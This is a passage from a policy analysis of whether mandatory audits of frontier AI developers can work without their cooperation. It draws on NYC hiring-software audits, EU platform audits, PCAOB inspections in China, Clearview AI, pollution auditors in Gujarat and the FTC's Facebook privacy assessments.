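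The calculation leaves out reputation, which may matter more than the fine in Illinois. A lawsuit over a refused audit would alarm customers and insurers and could encourage legislators to raise the penalties. An Illinois developer also has little reason to refuse openly, because it can choose an undemanding auditor, make that auditor work on its premises, and redact the report. Keeping the auditor out might therefore be worth much less than $50 million. A developer that conceals information can be punished only if it is discovered, so the EU's threshold of 4.2 per cent would be harder to reach for concealment than for open refusal.

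### Enforcement so far

Authorities have only begun to use these powers on frontier developers. The Commission sent requests for information in August 2026, the month its power to fine general-purpose AI developers took effect. Requests are among its mildest tools, but they can make a later case easier, because the Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer to a formal request without proving that the company's model is dangerous.

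California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The suit can't test whether a state can force an audit on an unwilling developer, because neither SB 813 nor, according to Cooley, the state's 2025 transparency law requires developers to undergo one. But litigation can compel disclosures that the audit laws don't. Each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, which is closer to a private interview than anything Illinois guarantees its auditors. The state needs grounds to sue first, so this usually happens after something has gone wrong.

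In Illinois, the first deadline is 1 January 2027, when large developers must file statements naming their owners and a contact person. The attorney general cannot bring a case over a missed audit before 2028.

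## Whether companies have complied with audits required by law

Nobody knows yet whether frontier developers will obey audit laws, but how other companies have responded to regulators offers some evidence. New York City requires employers to have their hiring software audited, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. American inspectors spent more than a decade trying to examine accounting firms in China. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police forces, has denied that European privacy regulators have any authority over it. Its case shows what can happen when an AI company openly rejects a regulator's authority, although no regulator ordered it to hire an auditor.

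### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates automated employment decision tools, software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023 and can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

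The auditor's main job is to compare how often the software favours each group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is four-fifths of the men's, so their "impact ratio" is 0.8. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3 complies by publishing that ratio, but a rejected applicant could then cite it in a lawsuit.

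For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell students search for audits and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. The students searched as a determined job seeker might, for up to half an hour per employer. They found audits from only 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 95 per cent may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other judgements. Two companies could buy identical software and only one would need an audit, because managers at the other say they treat the score as one factor among several. Outsiders can't check this, so someone who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer owed one. Wright and colleagues call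 this "null compliance". When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers for the researchers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, which is a lawful way to avoid an audit.

Some employers knew they were covered and still kept their audits private. Several auditors said clients had paid them to audit a covered tool and then declined to post the report. This can make financial sense because a single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500, while a discrimination case based on the published numbers could cost much more. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool. Of the 386 ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. Employers with bad results may have published less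 often, but the published figures could also be wrong.

Compliance had not obviously improved a year later. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that in September 2024 a public tracker listed 25 companies that had posted audits, and that two of them had since removed theirs. By November of that year, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, some of them posted by software vendors and auditors. They found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 per cent used applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap may exaggerate the evasion. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection of audits. Some employers or auditors had also replaced each old audit with the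 new one.

### A regulator that waited for complaints

DCWP mostly waited for applicants to complain, but rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. The agency told Columbia News Service in 2024 that it had received no complaints.

The New York State Comptroller, who reviews the performance of public agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. Part of the problem was the city's 311 hotline, where 75 per cent of test calls by the Comptroller's staff never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

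DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that DCWP acknowledged it lacked technical expertise but didn't consistently use the help available from the city's technology office.

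The choice of companies was a more basic flaw. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and DCWP took the 32 companies from those lists. Its review could therefore find faults in published audits, but it could not catch an employer that had ignored the law and published none.

Sources disagree on whether DCWP could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that it could do so but rarely did. Either way, the agency showed little interest in investigating. In testimony to the city council, DCWP described the subject as outside its scope and promised an "education-first" approach. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for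 any. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to set up a process for finding violators nobody had complained about.

DCWP has since become more aggressive in other areas. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner (Sam Levine), plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In September 2026 the agency announced a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. If it put similar effort into hiring software, many more audits might appear. Employers haven't faced a determined regulator under Local Law 144, so the law's record is good evidence of weak enforcement but very little evidence of whether they would defy a regulator like that.

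### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves much less doubt about who needs an audit. The European Commission publicly designates the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each of them must pay an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it meets its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates. It must also give its auditors the access and help they need, including answers to their questions. Platforms must publish the results. Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit* puts the maximum fine for breaking the Act at 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

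Almost every designated platform has hired an auditor and published the report. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts 19 providers that published reports at the end of 2024. According to Compact (2026), a magazine from the accounting firm KPMG, every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. The next round of reports came out in late 2025 and covered 23 services, 19 of which received negative opinions. Temu, a shopping platform, and XNXX, a pornography site, did not publish theirs with the others.

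A platform can receive a negative overall opinion for failing a few duties, so such an opinion is often less serious than it sounds. KPMG (2026) counted the auditors' conclusions on each duty. In the second year, 79 per cent were positive, 15 per cent were positive with comments and 6 per cent were negative, compared with 11 per cent negative in the first year. The share of negative conclusions may have fallen because platforms improved their conduct, or because they learned to document it in the way auditors like.

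Auditors can also issue a disclaimer, which means they decline to reach a conclusion. A company that gave its auditor too little evidence ought to receive one, so disclaimers could be a useful sign of non-cooperation. In the first round, two platforms received an overall disclaimer and several others received disclaimers on particular duties. But KPMG links these disclaimers to formal investigations the Commission had already opened into six platforms and a search engine. The auditors presumably didn't want to contradict the Commission before it had decided. As a result, they said least about some of the duties the Commission most suspected platforms of breaking.

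An absence of disclaimers for missing evidence would be weak proof that platforms were candid, since auditors can't report missing evidence if they don't know it exists. The DSA Observatory also found that platforms had defined some of their own compliance benchmarks and that auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law themselves. European platforms could therefore influence the standard, but they had to be audited, unlike New York employers, who could decide whether the law applied to them.

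### How platforms answered criticism

If an audit isn't fully positive, the law requires the platform to adopt a report within a month on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. The platform can decline a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any other steps it has taken.

The first auditor of X, formerly Twitter, was FTI Consulting, which was more critical than other companies' auditors, including about duties that the Commission was already investigating. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X replaced FTI with BDO instead of working to implement FTI's recommendations. X (2025) then published BDO's report, which covers August 2024 to June 2025. Companies also change auditors for other reasons, such as price, so outsiders can't prove that X was punishing FTI. Other auditors could still reasonably conclude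 that they might lose a client if they write a harsh report.

X has behaved somewhat like the hypothetical Plainfield. It has fought the Commission over the Act but still hired auditors and published their reports. This suggests that a platform can hire an auditor and publish the audit report, as the Act requires, without accepting the review, but it doesn't show how openly X answered its auditors' questions.

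In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the first such fine on a very large platform. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) lists three violations: misleading blue check marks, an inadequate advertising archive, and restrictions on researchers' access to public data. The Commission addressed the decision to three companies and to Elon Musk personally, because he controls them. This makes it harder for an owner to avoid a fine by keeping the money in another company.

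In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million because the company had assessed the risk of illegal products using general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, according to The Paypers' *The European Commission fines Temu EUR 200 mln for DSA violations*. The Commission later fined AliExpress €550 million, then the largest penalty under the Act. Mondaq's *European Commission Fines AliExpress €550million, Emphasising E-commerce Platforms' Responsibilities To Consumers* reports that AliExpress apparently intends to appeal.

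None of these fines was for refusing an audit or misleading an auditor. The Commission also gathered much of its own evidence. In Temu's case, an independent organisation bought products as an ordinary customer would and found that many of the chargers failed basic safety tests. The fines make the Commission's threats more credible, but they don't show that it would detect or punish a platform that gave its auditor narrow answers.

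Even with these powers, the Commission worries about losing companies' goodwill. EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, asked it to release the full decision against X. The Commission refused, partly because publication "could jeopardize the willingness of undertakings to cooperate", according to Alaphilippe's *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (2026). The US House of Representatives published the decision instead. The Commission also sometimes accepts promises from companies. On 30 November 2026, it accepted Meta's commitments to give Facebook and Instagram users accessible complaint systems, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026).

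### American inspections of Chinese audit firms

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Foreign audit firms must also admit inspectors, and the board works in more than 50 jurisdictions. In China, it made almost no progress for over a decade. DLA Piper (2022) explains that the Chinese authorities obstructed inspections by invoking state secrets laws, among other things.

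The Chinese audit firms had registered with the PCAOB, which they had to do to audit American-listed clients, but they argued that Chinese law forbade them to hand over their working papers. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting networks for withholding such papers. Four of them settled in 2015 for $500,000 each. Some of these firms may have wanted to admit inspectors, and others may have been glad of an excuse not to, but nobody could tell which, because the government would have stopped a willing firm too. The dispute is therefore poor evidence about how companies behave when they are free to choose.

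American regulators could already bar the firms from auditing American-listed companies. An SEC judge ordered a six-month ban in 2014, but it never took effect. The ban would have disrupted American multinationals that relied on the firms to audit their Chinese operations. Like the television regulator in Ayres and Braithwaite's example, the SEC had a punishment too drastic to use easily.

Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, the SEC had to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. The penalty therefore no longer depended on regulators' willingness to impose it. The ban would also harm Chinese companies that wanted American investors, and so the government that wanted those companies to grow. According to Inquirer Business' *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection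 access* (2022), around 200 companies, including Alibaba, risked removal from American exchanges.

In August 2022 American and Chinese regulators signed an agreement on access, and American inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn. On 15 December the PCAOB (2022) announced that it had secured complete access for the first time. Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022) explains that this reset the three-year countdown rather than abolishing it, so China would face the same threat if it obstructed inspectors again.

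PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) credits the Act for China's compromise. The board had an interest in praising a law that had strengthened its bargaining position, but the timing supports its claim. Negotiations had failed for years, then succeeded within two years of the Act. China may also have had other reasons to compromise in 2022, when its economy was weak and foreign investors were nervous.

The inspectors looked at parts of eight audits by KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong. In seven, they found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. SEC Actions' *Will China Finally Permit Audit Inspections?* (2022) quotes the board's earlier warning that access was not "a clean bill of health" for the firms. The results show that inspectors can find serious faults after a threat has secured their access. They don't prove that China had been hiding unusually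 bad work, because high error rates are common in a country's first inspections.

Two weeks before the agreement, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange, and they left before the inspectors arrived. They cited low trading volumes and the cost of being listed, though they may also have wanted to keep American inspectors away from their auditors. An investor protection law still protects investors when such a company leaves, because Americans can no longer buy its shares on the exchange. But an AI developer that left a market to avoid an audit could still endanger people there, for example through a model that anyone can download or a cyberattack launched from abroad.

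### Clearview AI and European regulators

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from websites and social media into a database that its customers search to identify people. In May 2022, the UK's Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview appealed, arguing among other things that the commissioner had no jurisdiction over it.

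Clearview won at first, in October 2023, when the First-tier Tribunal held that the company's activities came within the territorial scope of the data protection rules but outside their subject matter, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* says this was because Clearview worked exclusively for foreign governments. The Upper Tribunal reversed the decision two years later, and on 19 December 2025 it gave Clearview permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal.

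A loss there would not end the case. A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO* notes that the First-tier Tribunal has yet to consider Clearview's other objections to the penalty. British law bars the commissioner from collecting a fine while an appeal is pending. By the end of 2025, three and a half years after the fine, judges had considered whether the commissioner could impose it but not whether Clearview deserved it.

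In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French regulators also fined Clearview €20 million each. The French regulator had sent the company a list of questions and received only partial answers, then ordered it to stop collecting French residents' images and received no reply. In 2023 the French regulator fined the company another €5.2 million because it had not shown that it had complied. The Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024 and noted that the earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct. It said it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

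These penalties come to about €96 million, and no authority is publicly known to have collected any of it. Clearview said it had no office or customers in the EU and was not subject to EU data protection law. French and Dutch regulators can't easily seize money in New York, and Clearview had no European sales for them to stop.

Clearview used its right of appeal in Britain, which is different from refusing to obey, and one tribunal agreed with it. But it did not reply to the French order, and it lost the right to appeal the Dutch decision because it had not objected. A company with no local assets can gain from either approach, since litigation postpones the fine for years and silence may postpone it indefinitely.

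Clearview has behaved differently in the United States, where courts can reach its money and its customers. In 2022, it settled the ACLU's lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law and agreed to stop giving most private companies in the country access to its database. In 2025, a federal judge approved another settlement, which gives a 23 per cent stake in the company to people whose faces it had collected. Clearview conceded much more to these private plaintiffs than to European governments, though there is no sign that it had come to agree with either.

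### What the four cases have in common

The table compares the conditions that each regulator faced.

| | Can the regulator see non-compliance? | Largest sanction | Control of market access | Assets within reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City and employers | Seldom, because employers judge whether the law covers them | $1,500 per violation per day | An employer may not use an unaudited tool but can still hire people | Yes | 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit in late 2023 |
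| EU and online platforms | Yes for a missing report, much less for withheld facts | 6 per cent of worldwide turnover | Courts can suspend a service temporarily as a last resort | Yes, in most cases | 19 providers published in the first round and most services in the second, though 19 of 23 received negative opinions |
| PCAOB and Chinese audit firms | Yes, the refusal was open | A ban on trading the shares of about 200 client companies | Strong, through stock exchange listings | Few belonging to the auditors, but their clients needed American investors | Over a decade of refusal, then full access in 2022 |
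| European regulators and Clearview AI | Yes, the refusal was open | About €96 million on the Continent and £7.5 million in the UK | Almost none, since it had no European customers to lose | None known | No payment publicly known; the UK case went on to the Court of Appeal |

The size of a fine doesn't by itself explain whether a company complies. The settlement that gave away 23 per cent of Clearview valued the company at about $225 million, and its European fines came to more than two-fifths of that. Those fines were far heavier in proportion than the €120 million fine was for X and its owners, yet Clearview could ignore them because nobody could make it pay.

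Detection doesn't fully explain compliance either, since China and Clearview both refused openly and only China gave way. Chinese companies risked losing access to American capital, while Clearview had no European business to lose. In New York, however, poor detection may have been enough to make the law ineffective. An employer that can plausibly say the law doesn't cover it has little to fear from any fine, even one much larger than $1,500 a day.

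New York and the EU differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause. The Commission supervises a couple of dozen well-known companies, chooses them itself, can impose very large fines and has staff who want to do so. DCWP oversaw thousands of employers, could impose only small fines and considered the subject outside its scope. New York has not tried requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it needs none. That alone might have produced many more audits. Higher fines, also untried there, might have changed almost nothing without such a requirement.

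Each of the four conditions in the table can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. Large platforms have both European customers and European assets, and Clearview has neither, so these two cases can't show whether market access or seizable assets matters more. The China case partly separates them, because the threat to the audit firms' clients worked even though the firms' own assets were mostly out of reach. But a government made the decision there, and a government may respond to a loss that a company's managers would accept.

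Comparing the same party under different conditions is more informative. China refused inspections for years and allowed them after Congress threatened its companies' listings. Clearview made large concessions in American courts but did not answer the French order. The difference did not depend on voluntary acceptance in either case. Both cases suggest that a credible threat of losing something valuable led to compliance, though other conditions also differed and there are only two comparisons.

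The frontier developers that Illinois covers resemble the European platforms more than New York's employers, because there is little doubt about whom the law covers and a missing audit will be easy to notice. But they face much smaller penalties than the platforms. None of the four cases combines a publicly visible violation with a fine that a company can easily afford and will probably have to pay, so these cases don't show how developers will respond when the first Illinois audits fall due. A developer abroad with no American business would be more like Clearview.

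## Whether audits of unwilling companies are truthful and change conduct

A developer could meet the Illinois deadline for hiring an auditor, publish the report on time and still give the public a false picture of its models. The evidence on whether compulsory audits are accurate comes from other industries, and the best of it is from factories in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

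Since 1996, the most polluting types of industrial plant in Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Many of them hire and pay a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution control board. Under the rules, an audit firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certification for an inaccurate report. A plant that doesn't submit an audit can be closed and have its water and electricity cut off.

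Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit reports unreliable. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements. The plants were unwilling participants; industry had sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audit requirement.

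The researchers worked with the board on an experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put 233 plants under a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform made four changes:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
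3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported airborne particles just within the legal limit (75 to 100 per cent of it) at 73 per cent of these plants, but the re-checks found levels in that range at only 19 per cent. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants as over the limit, while the re-checks found 59 per cent. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

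The reform cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some auditors still misreported results. At reformed plants, auditors put 39 per cent of particle readings just within the limit, while re-checks put 14 per cent there.

### Honest reports about unwilling plants

The experiment matters to the dispute about acceptance because the reform changed the auditors' incentives but did nothing to win the plants' consent. The board only sent each plant a letter about the new rules. Plants under those rules were no keener to take part. In the first year, 70 per cent of them submitted an audit, compared with 74 per cent of the others. In the second year the figures were 70 and 64 per cent, and chance could explain both differences. Duflo and her colleagues did not survey managers' opinions of the audits, but the reform gave managers no obvious reason to like them more.

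Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the reformed rules, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

This is strong evidence against the claim that an auditor can learn the truth only from a company that accepts the audit. But the auditors in Gujarat already knew what to look for. They measured a fixed list of pollutants at known outlets, and the re-checkers went back to the same places. If a plant had emptied its waste through a hidden pipe, neither group would have found it. Auditors could miss Plainfield's experimental model in the same way, because they may not know to look for it.

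The reform also did little to get more plants to file audits, and about 30 per cent filed none under either system. Some had closed or did not think the rule covered them, while others chose to risk the penalty. Duflo and her colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits under the old system.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Auditors' pollution readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped, but the researchers had not randomised that step separately. They also argue that some of the changes would fail alone. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and report whatever the plant's managers wanted. A legislature that adopted only the random assignment of auditors could therefore not count on an 80 per cent improvement. Illinois has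 not adopted random assignment, and developers there will choose and pay their own auditors.

### Which plants became cleaner

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The improvement came mostly from lower water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

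The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants had reduced their pollution, but often not to a legal level. The size of the average effect also depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants audited under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

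The board's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants improved. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in less than 10 per cent of cases where its inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, and in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold. A plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to be punished severely even if an auditor reported it honestly, so it had little reason to spend money on filters.

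An AI audit law could have the same result. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would apply only to a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer whose safeguards were merely poor, like a plant slightly over the limit, might have little reason to improve them if it expected nobody to act on the audit report, even an accurate one.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook had a compulsory outside reviewer for years, and the reviews missed one of the best-known privacy failures in the company's history. In 2011 the company settled a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, under an order that required it to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. Facebook agreed to these terms only to settle the case.

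The accounting firm PwC carried out the 2017 assessment and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to a redacted copy obtained by the privacy group EPIC (2018). By then Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested the personal data of 87 million Facebook users. According to Renda, a reporter for Courthouse News, it allegedly got the data from an app developer whose personality quiz collected information about the people who took it and their friends. The quiz had gathered data in 2015, and the assessment covered February 2015 to February 2017.

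According to Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook Failed to Catch Cambridge*, Facebook already knew about the misuse when PwC approved its controls. It is unclear whether Facebook told PwC. If it did not, it behaved much like Plainfield, and a duty to disclose known incidents might have helped. If it did, PwC left an important fact out of its report, and a more independent assessor would have been the better remedy.

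### Management's word as evidence

The form of the assessment made either failure easier. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explains that Facebook and Google both chose an "attestation", in which an assessor checks statements that the company's managers make about their own controls. The reasoning can become circular, because managers assert that their privacy programme is reasonable and the assessor relies on this to certify that it is. PwC's redacted report (2018) has a section called "Management's Assertion".

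Google's assessors checked seven very general points, such as whether the company had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar kind of certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. The certifier confirms that the athlete cleared it, but nobody else knows how high it was.

The privacy assessments fell far short of what FTC officials had expected. David Vladeck, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, had said that auditors would make sure the companies kept the promises in their privacy policies. The orders defined important terms loosely, and the companies used that freedom. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that a company could choose the standard for its own assessment and change it the next time, as Facebook did. Assessors needed only a "reasonable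 basis" for their conclusions, so a written policy often counted as evidence.

Gray found no sign that the assessors had traced where users' personal information went, inside or outside the companies, which is the omission most relevant to Cambridge Analytica. If an assessor had picked 100 app developers and asked what data each had received and what became of it, that might have exposed the quiz, or at least shown that Facebook could not answer the question. An assessor who checked only whether Facebook had a policy for app developers would have found one and looked no further. However, Gray worked from heavily redacted copies, so the assessors may have done some tracing that she could not see.

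The FTC could have made its own inquiries instead of relying on these reports. Gray points out that the orders required the companies to keep any documents that cast doubt on their compliance and to answer the agency's questions within ten days. But the agency had a small staff, and a favourable report from a large accounting firm would have made Facebook look like a low priority. A weak audit can therefore be worse than no audit if it leads a regulator to investigate other companies instead.

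### Critical reports after the scandal

The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC reached a different conclusion in its next assessment, finding that Facebook had not effectively implemented the required safeguards between 2017 and February 2019. The news came in the same week that Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in a new settlement with the FTC. The client, order and assessor had not changed, but PwC may have become stricter because of public scrutiny, or Facebook may have told it more.

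The new settlement let the FTC approve the assessor and required the assessor to look for gaps in the programme, according to *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* by Protti (2021), then Facebook's chief privacy officer for products. The consulting firm Protiviti did the first review under these rules and reported "gaps and weaknesses", according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Facebook and the FTC redacted the details before MLex received the report, so outsiders could not judge how serious the problems were.

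These later reports fit the lesson from Gujarat because assessors became more critical after their duties and the risks of leniency changed. But they are much weaker evidence because there was no comparison group. Facebook's managers may also have taken privacy more seriously after the scandal.

Illinois has repeated part of the original mistake, because its auditors will mostly measure a developer against the developer's own safety framework. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* distinguishes audits, which measure a company against criteria fixed in advance, from assessments, which measure it against standards the company sets. By that definition, some of the work in Illinois, whatever the statute calls it, will be closer to an assessment.

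### Symbolic compliance

*When organizations rule*, by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, offers a more general explanation of how companies can satisfy a law without achieving its purpose. Employers responded to American laws against discrimination at work by creating grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. People inside the organisations came to treat these as signs of compliance, and judges later did the same. The researchers call this process "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law regulates help to decide what counts as obeying it.

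An employer might, for instance, open a complaints office that never upholds a complaint. A judge who asks only whether the office exists will count it in the employer's favour, and other employers will learn that opening one is enough. Krieger, Best and Edelman looked for this pattern in a representative sample of federal opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, 2015). They found that employers were much more likely to win when judges inferred fair treatment from the existence of such structures without examining them.

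Employers with formal procedures may have discriminated less or hired better lawyers, so this result doesn't prove that the judges decided wrongly. But a judge who never asks whether a procedure works can't tell an employer that treats people fairly from one that only has good written policies.

Symbolic structures may also become useful over time. For example, a company could open a safety office for show and then hire someone who takes the job seriously. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's book on the subject, raises the question of when such structures might be effective. Edelman's theory explains why a structure can be empty better than it predicts which ones will be.

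An AI audit could become such a symbol. Gray mentions a 2015 FTC case against LifeLock, which sells identity theft protection. One commissioner dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. A developer with a favourable audit could make the same argument after an accident, and a California judge applying SB 813 could give a shallow audit more weight than it deserves. Judges could avoid this by asking what the auditor had tested and, in California, by reading the list of gaps that AB 1405 requires.

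### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Some companies go beyond symbolic compliance. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act and had promised to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

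The finding about threats supports the view that review bodies need developers' acceptance. A manager who volunteers to check for leaks may believe the checks are worthwhile, while one who promises under threat may do only enough to make the threat go away. But because Short and Toffel could not assign threats at random, the facilities that volunteered unprompted may also have been better run to begin with.

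The finding about surveillance and the behaviour of the poor compliers both support the mandate view. Close attention from regulators made a difference even to companies that had already promised to behave, which suggests that goodwill isn't enough. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement based on deterrence.

These results suggest that regulators should watch companies closely without threatening them at first. This advice is hard to apply to frontier developers, which made many of their promises about outside evaluators under political pressure rather than an explicit threat of penalties. Developers also face much less regular inspection than factories with smokestacks. The evidence suggests that promises alone are unlikely to last, especially when a developer has a poor safety record.

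### Penalties and companies

Penalties alone may not be enough to make companies obey a legal mandate. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime. They grouped the measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (which includes inspections) and combinations of these. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and its effect varied with the type of study. Combinations gave more encouraging results, which they compared to Braithwaite's responsive regulation.

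The evidence for a law that relies almost entirely on a large fine is therefore weak, but fines can still be useful. In Gujarat, the prospect of severe penalties seems to have made the dirtiest plants clean up, but only when accurate audits made those penalties more likely. A study of fines that didn't consider whether violations were detected could easily find no effect.

The underlying research is also poor. Schell-Busey and colleagues asked other researchers to define corporate crime more clearly and consistently, and the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) reports low confidence in their review. In *In Search of Donald Campbell*, Braithwaite (2016) praised the reviewers for finding so many useful studies but thought the studies were limited for most of the review's tests. He had reason to be less critical, since the result for combined measures favoured his own theory.

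### Legitimacy and its causes

Tyler argues that people obey authorities they consider legitimate. Many studies find that people who think the police treat them fairly also say they are more willing to obey the law, but fair treatment may not be the cause. Law-abiding people may have more pleasant encounters with the police, or a trusting person may both obey the law and be inclined to see officers as fair.

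In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that research had not plausibly shown that fair treatment by the police makes people obey the law. They reached a similar conclusion in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), though they found encouraging evidence that training improves officers' attitudes. In *The limits of procedural justice*, Thacher accepts that people who see the police as fair also tend to see them as legitimate, but he finds little evidence that deliberate efforts to treat people more fairly substantially increase their cooperation with the police.

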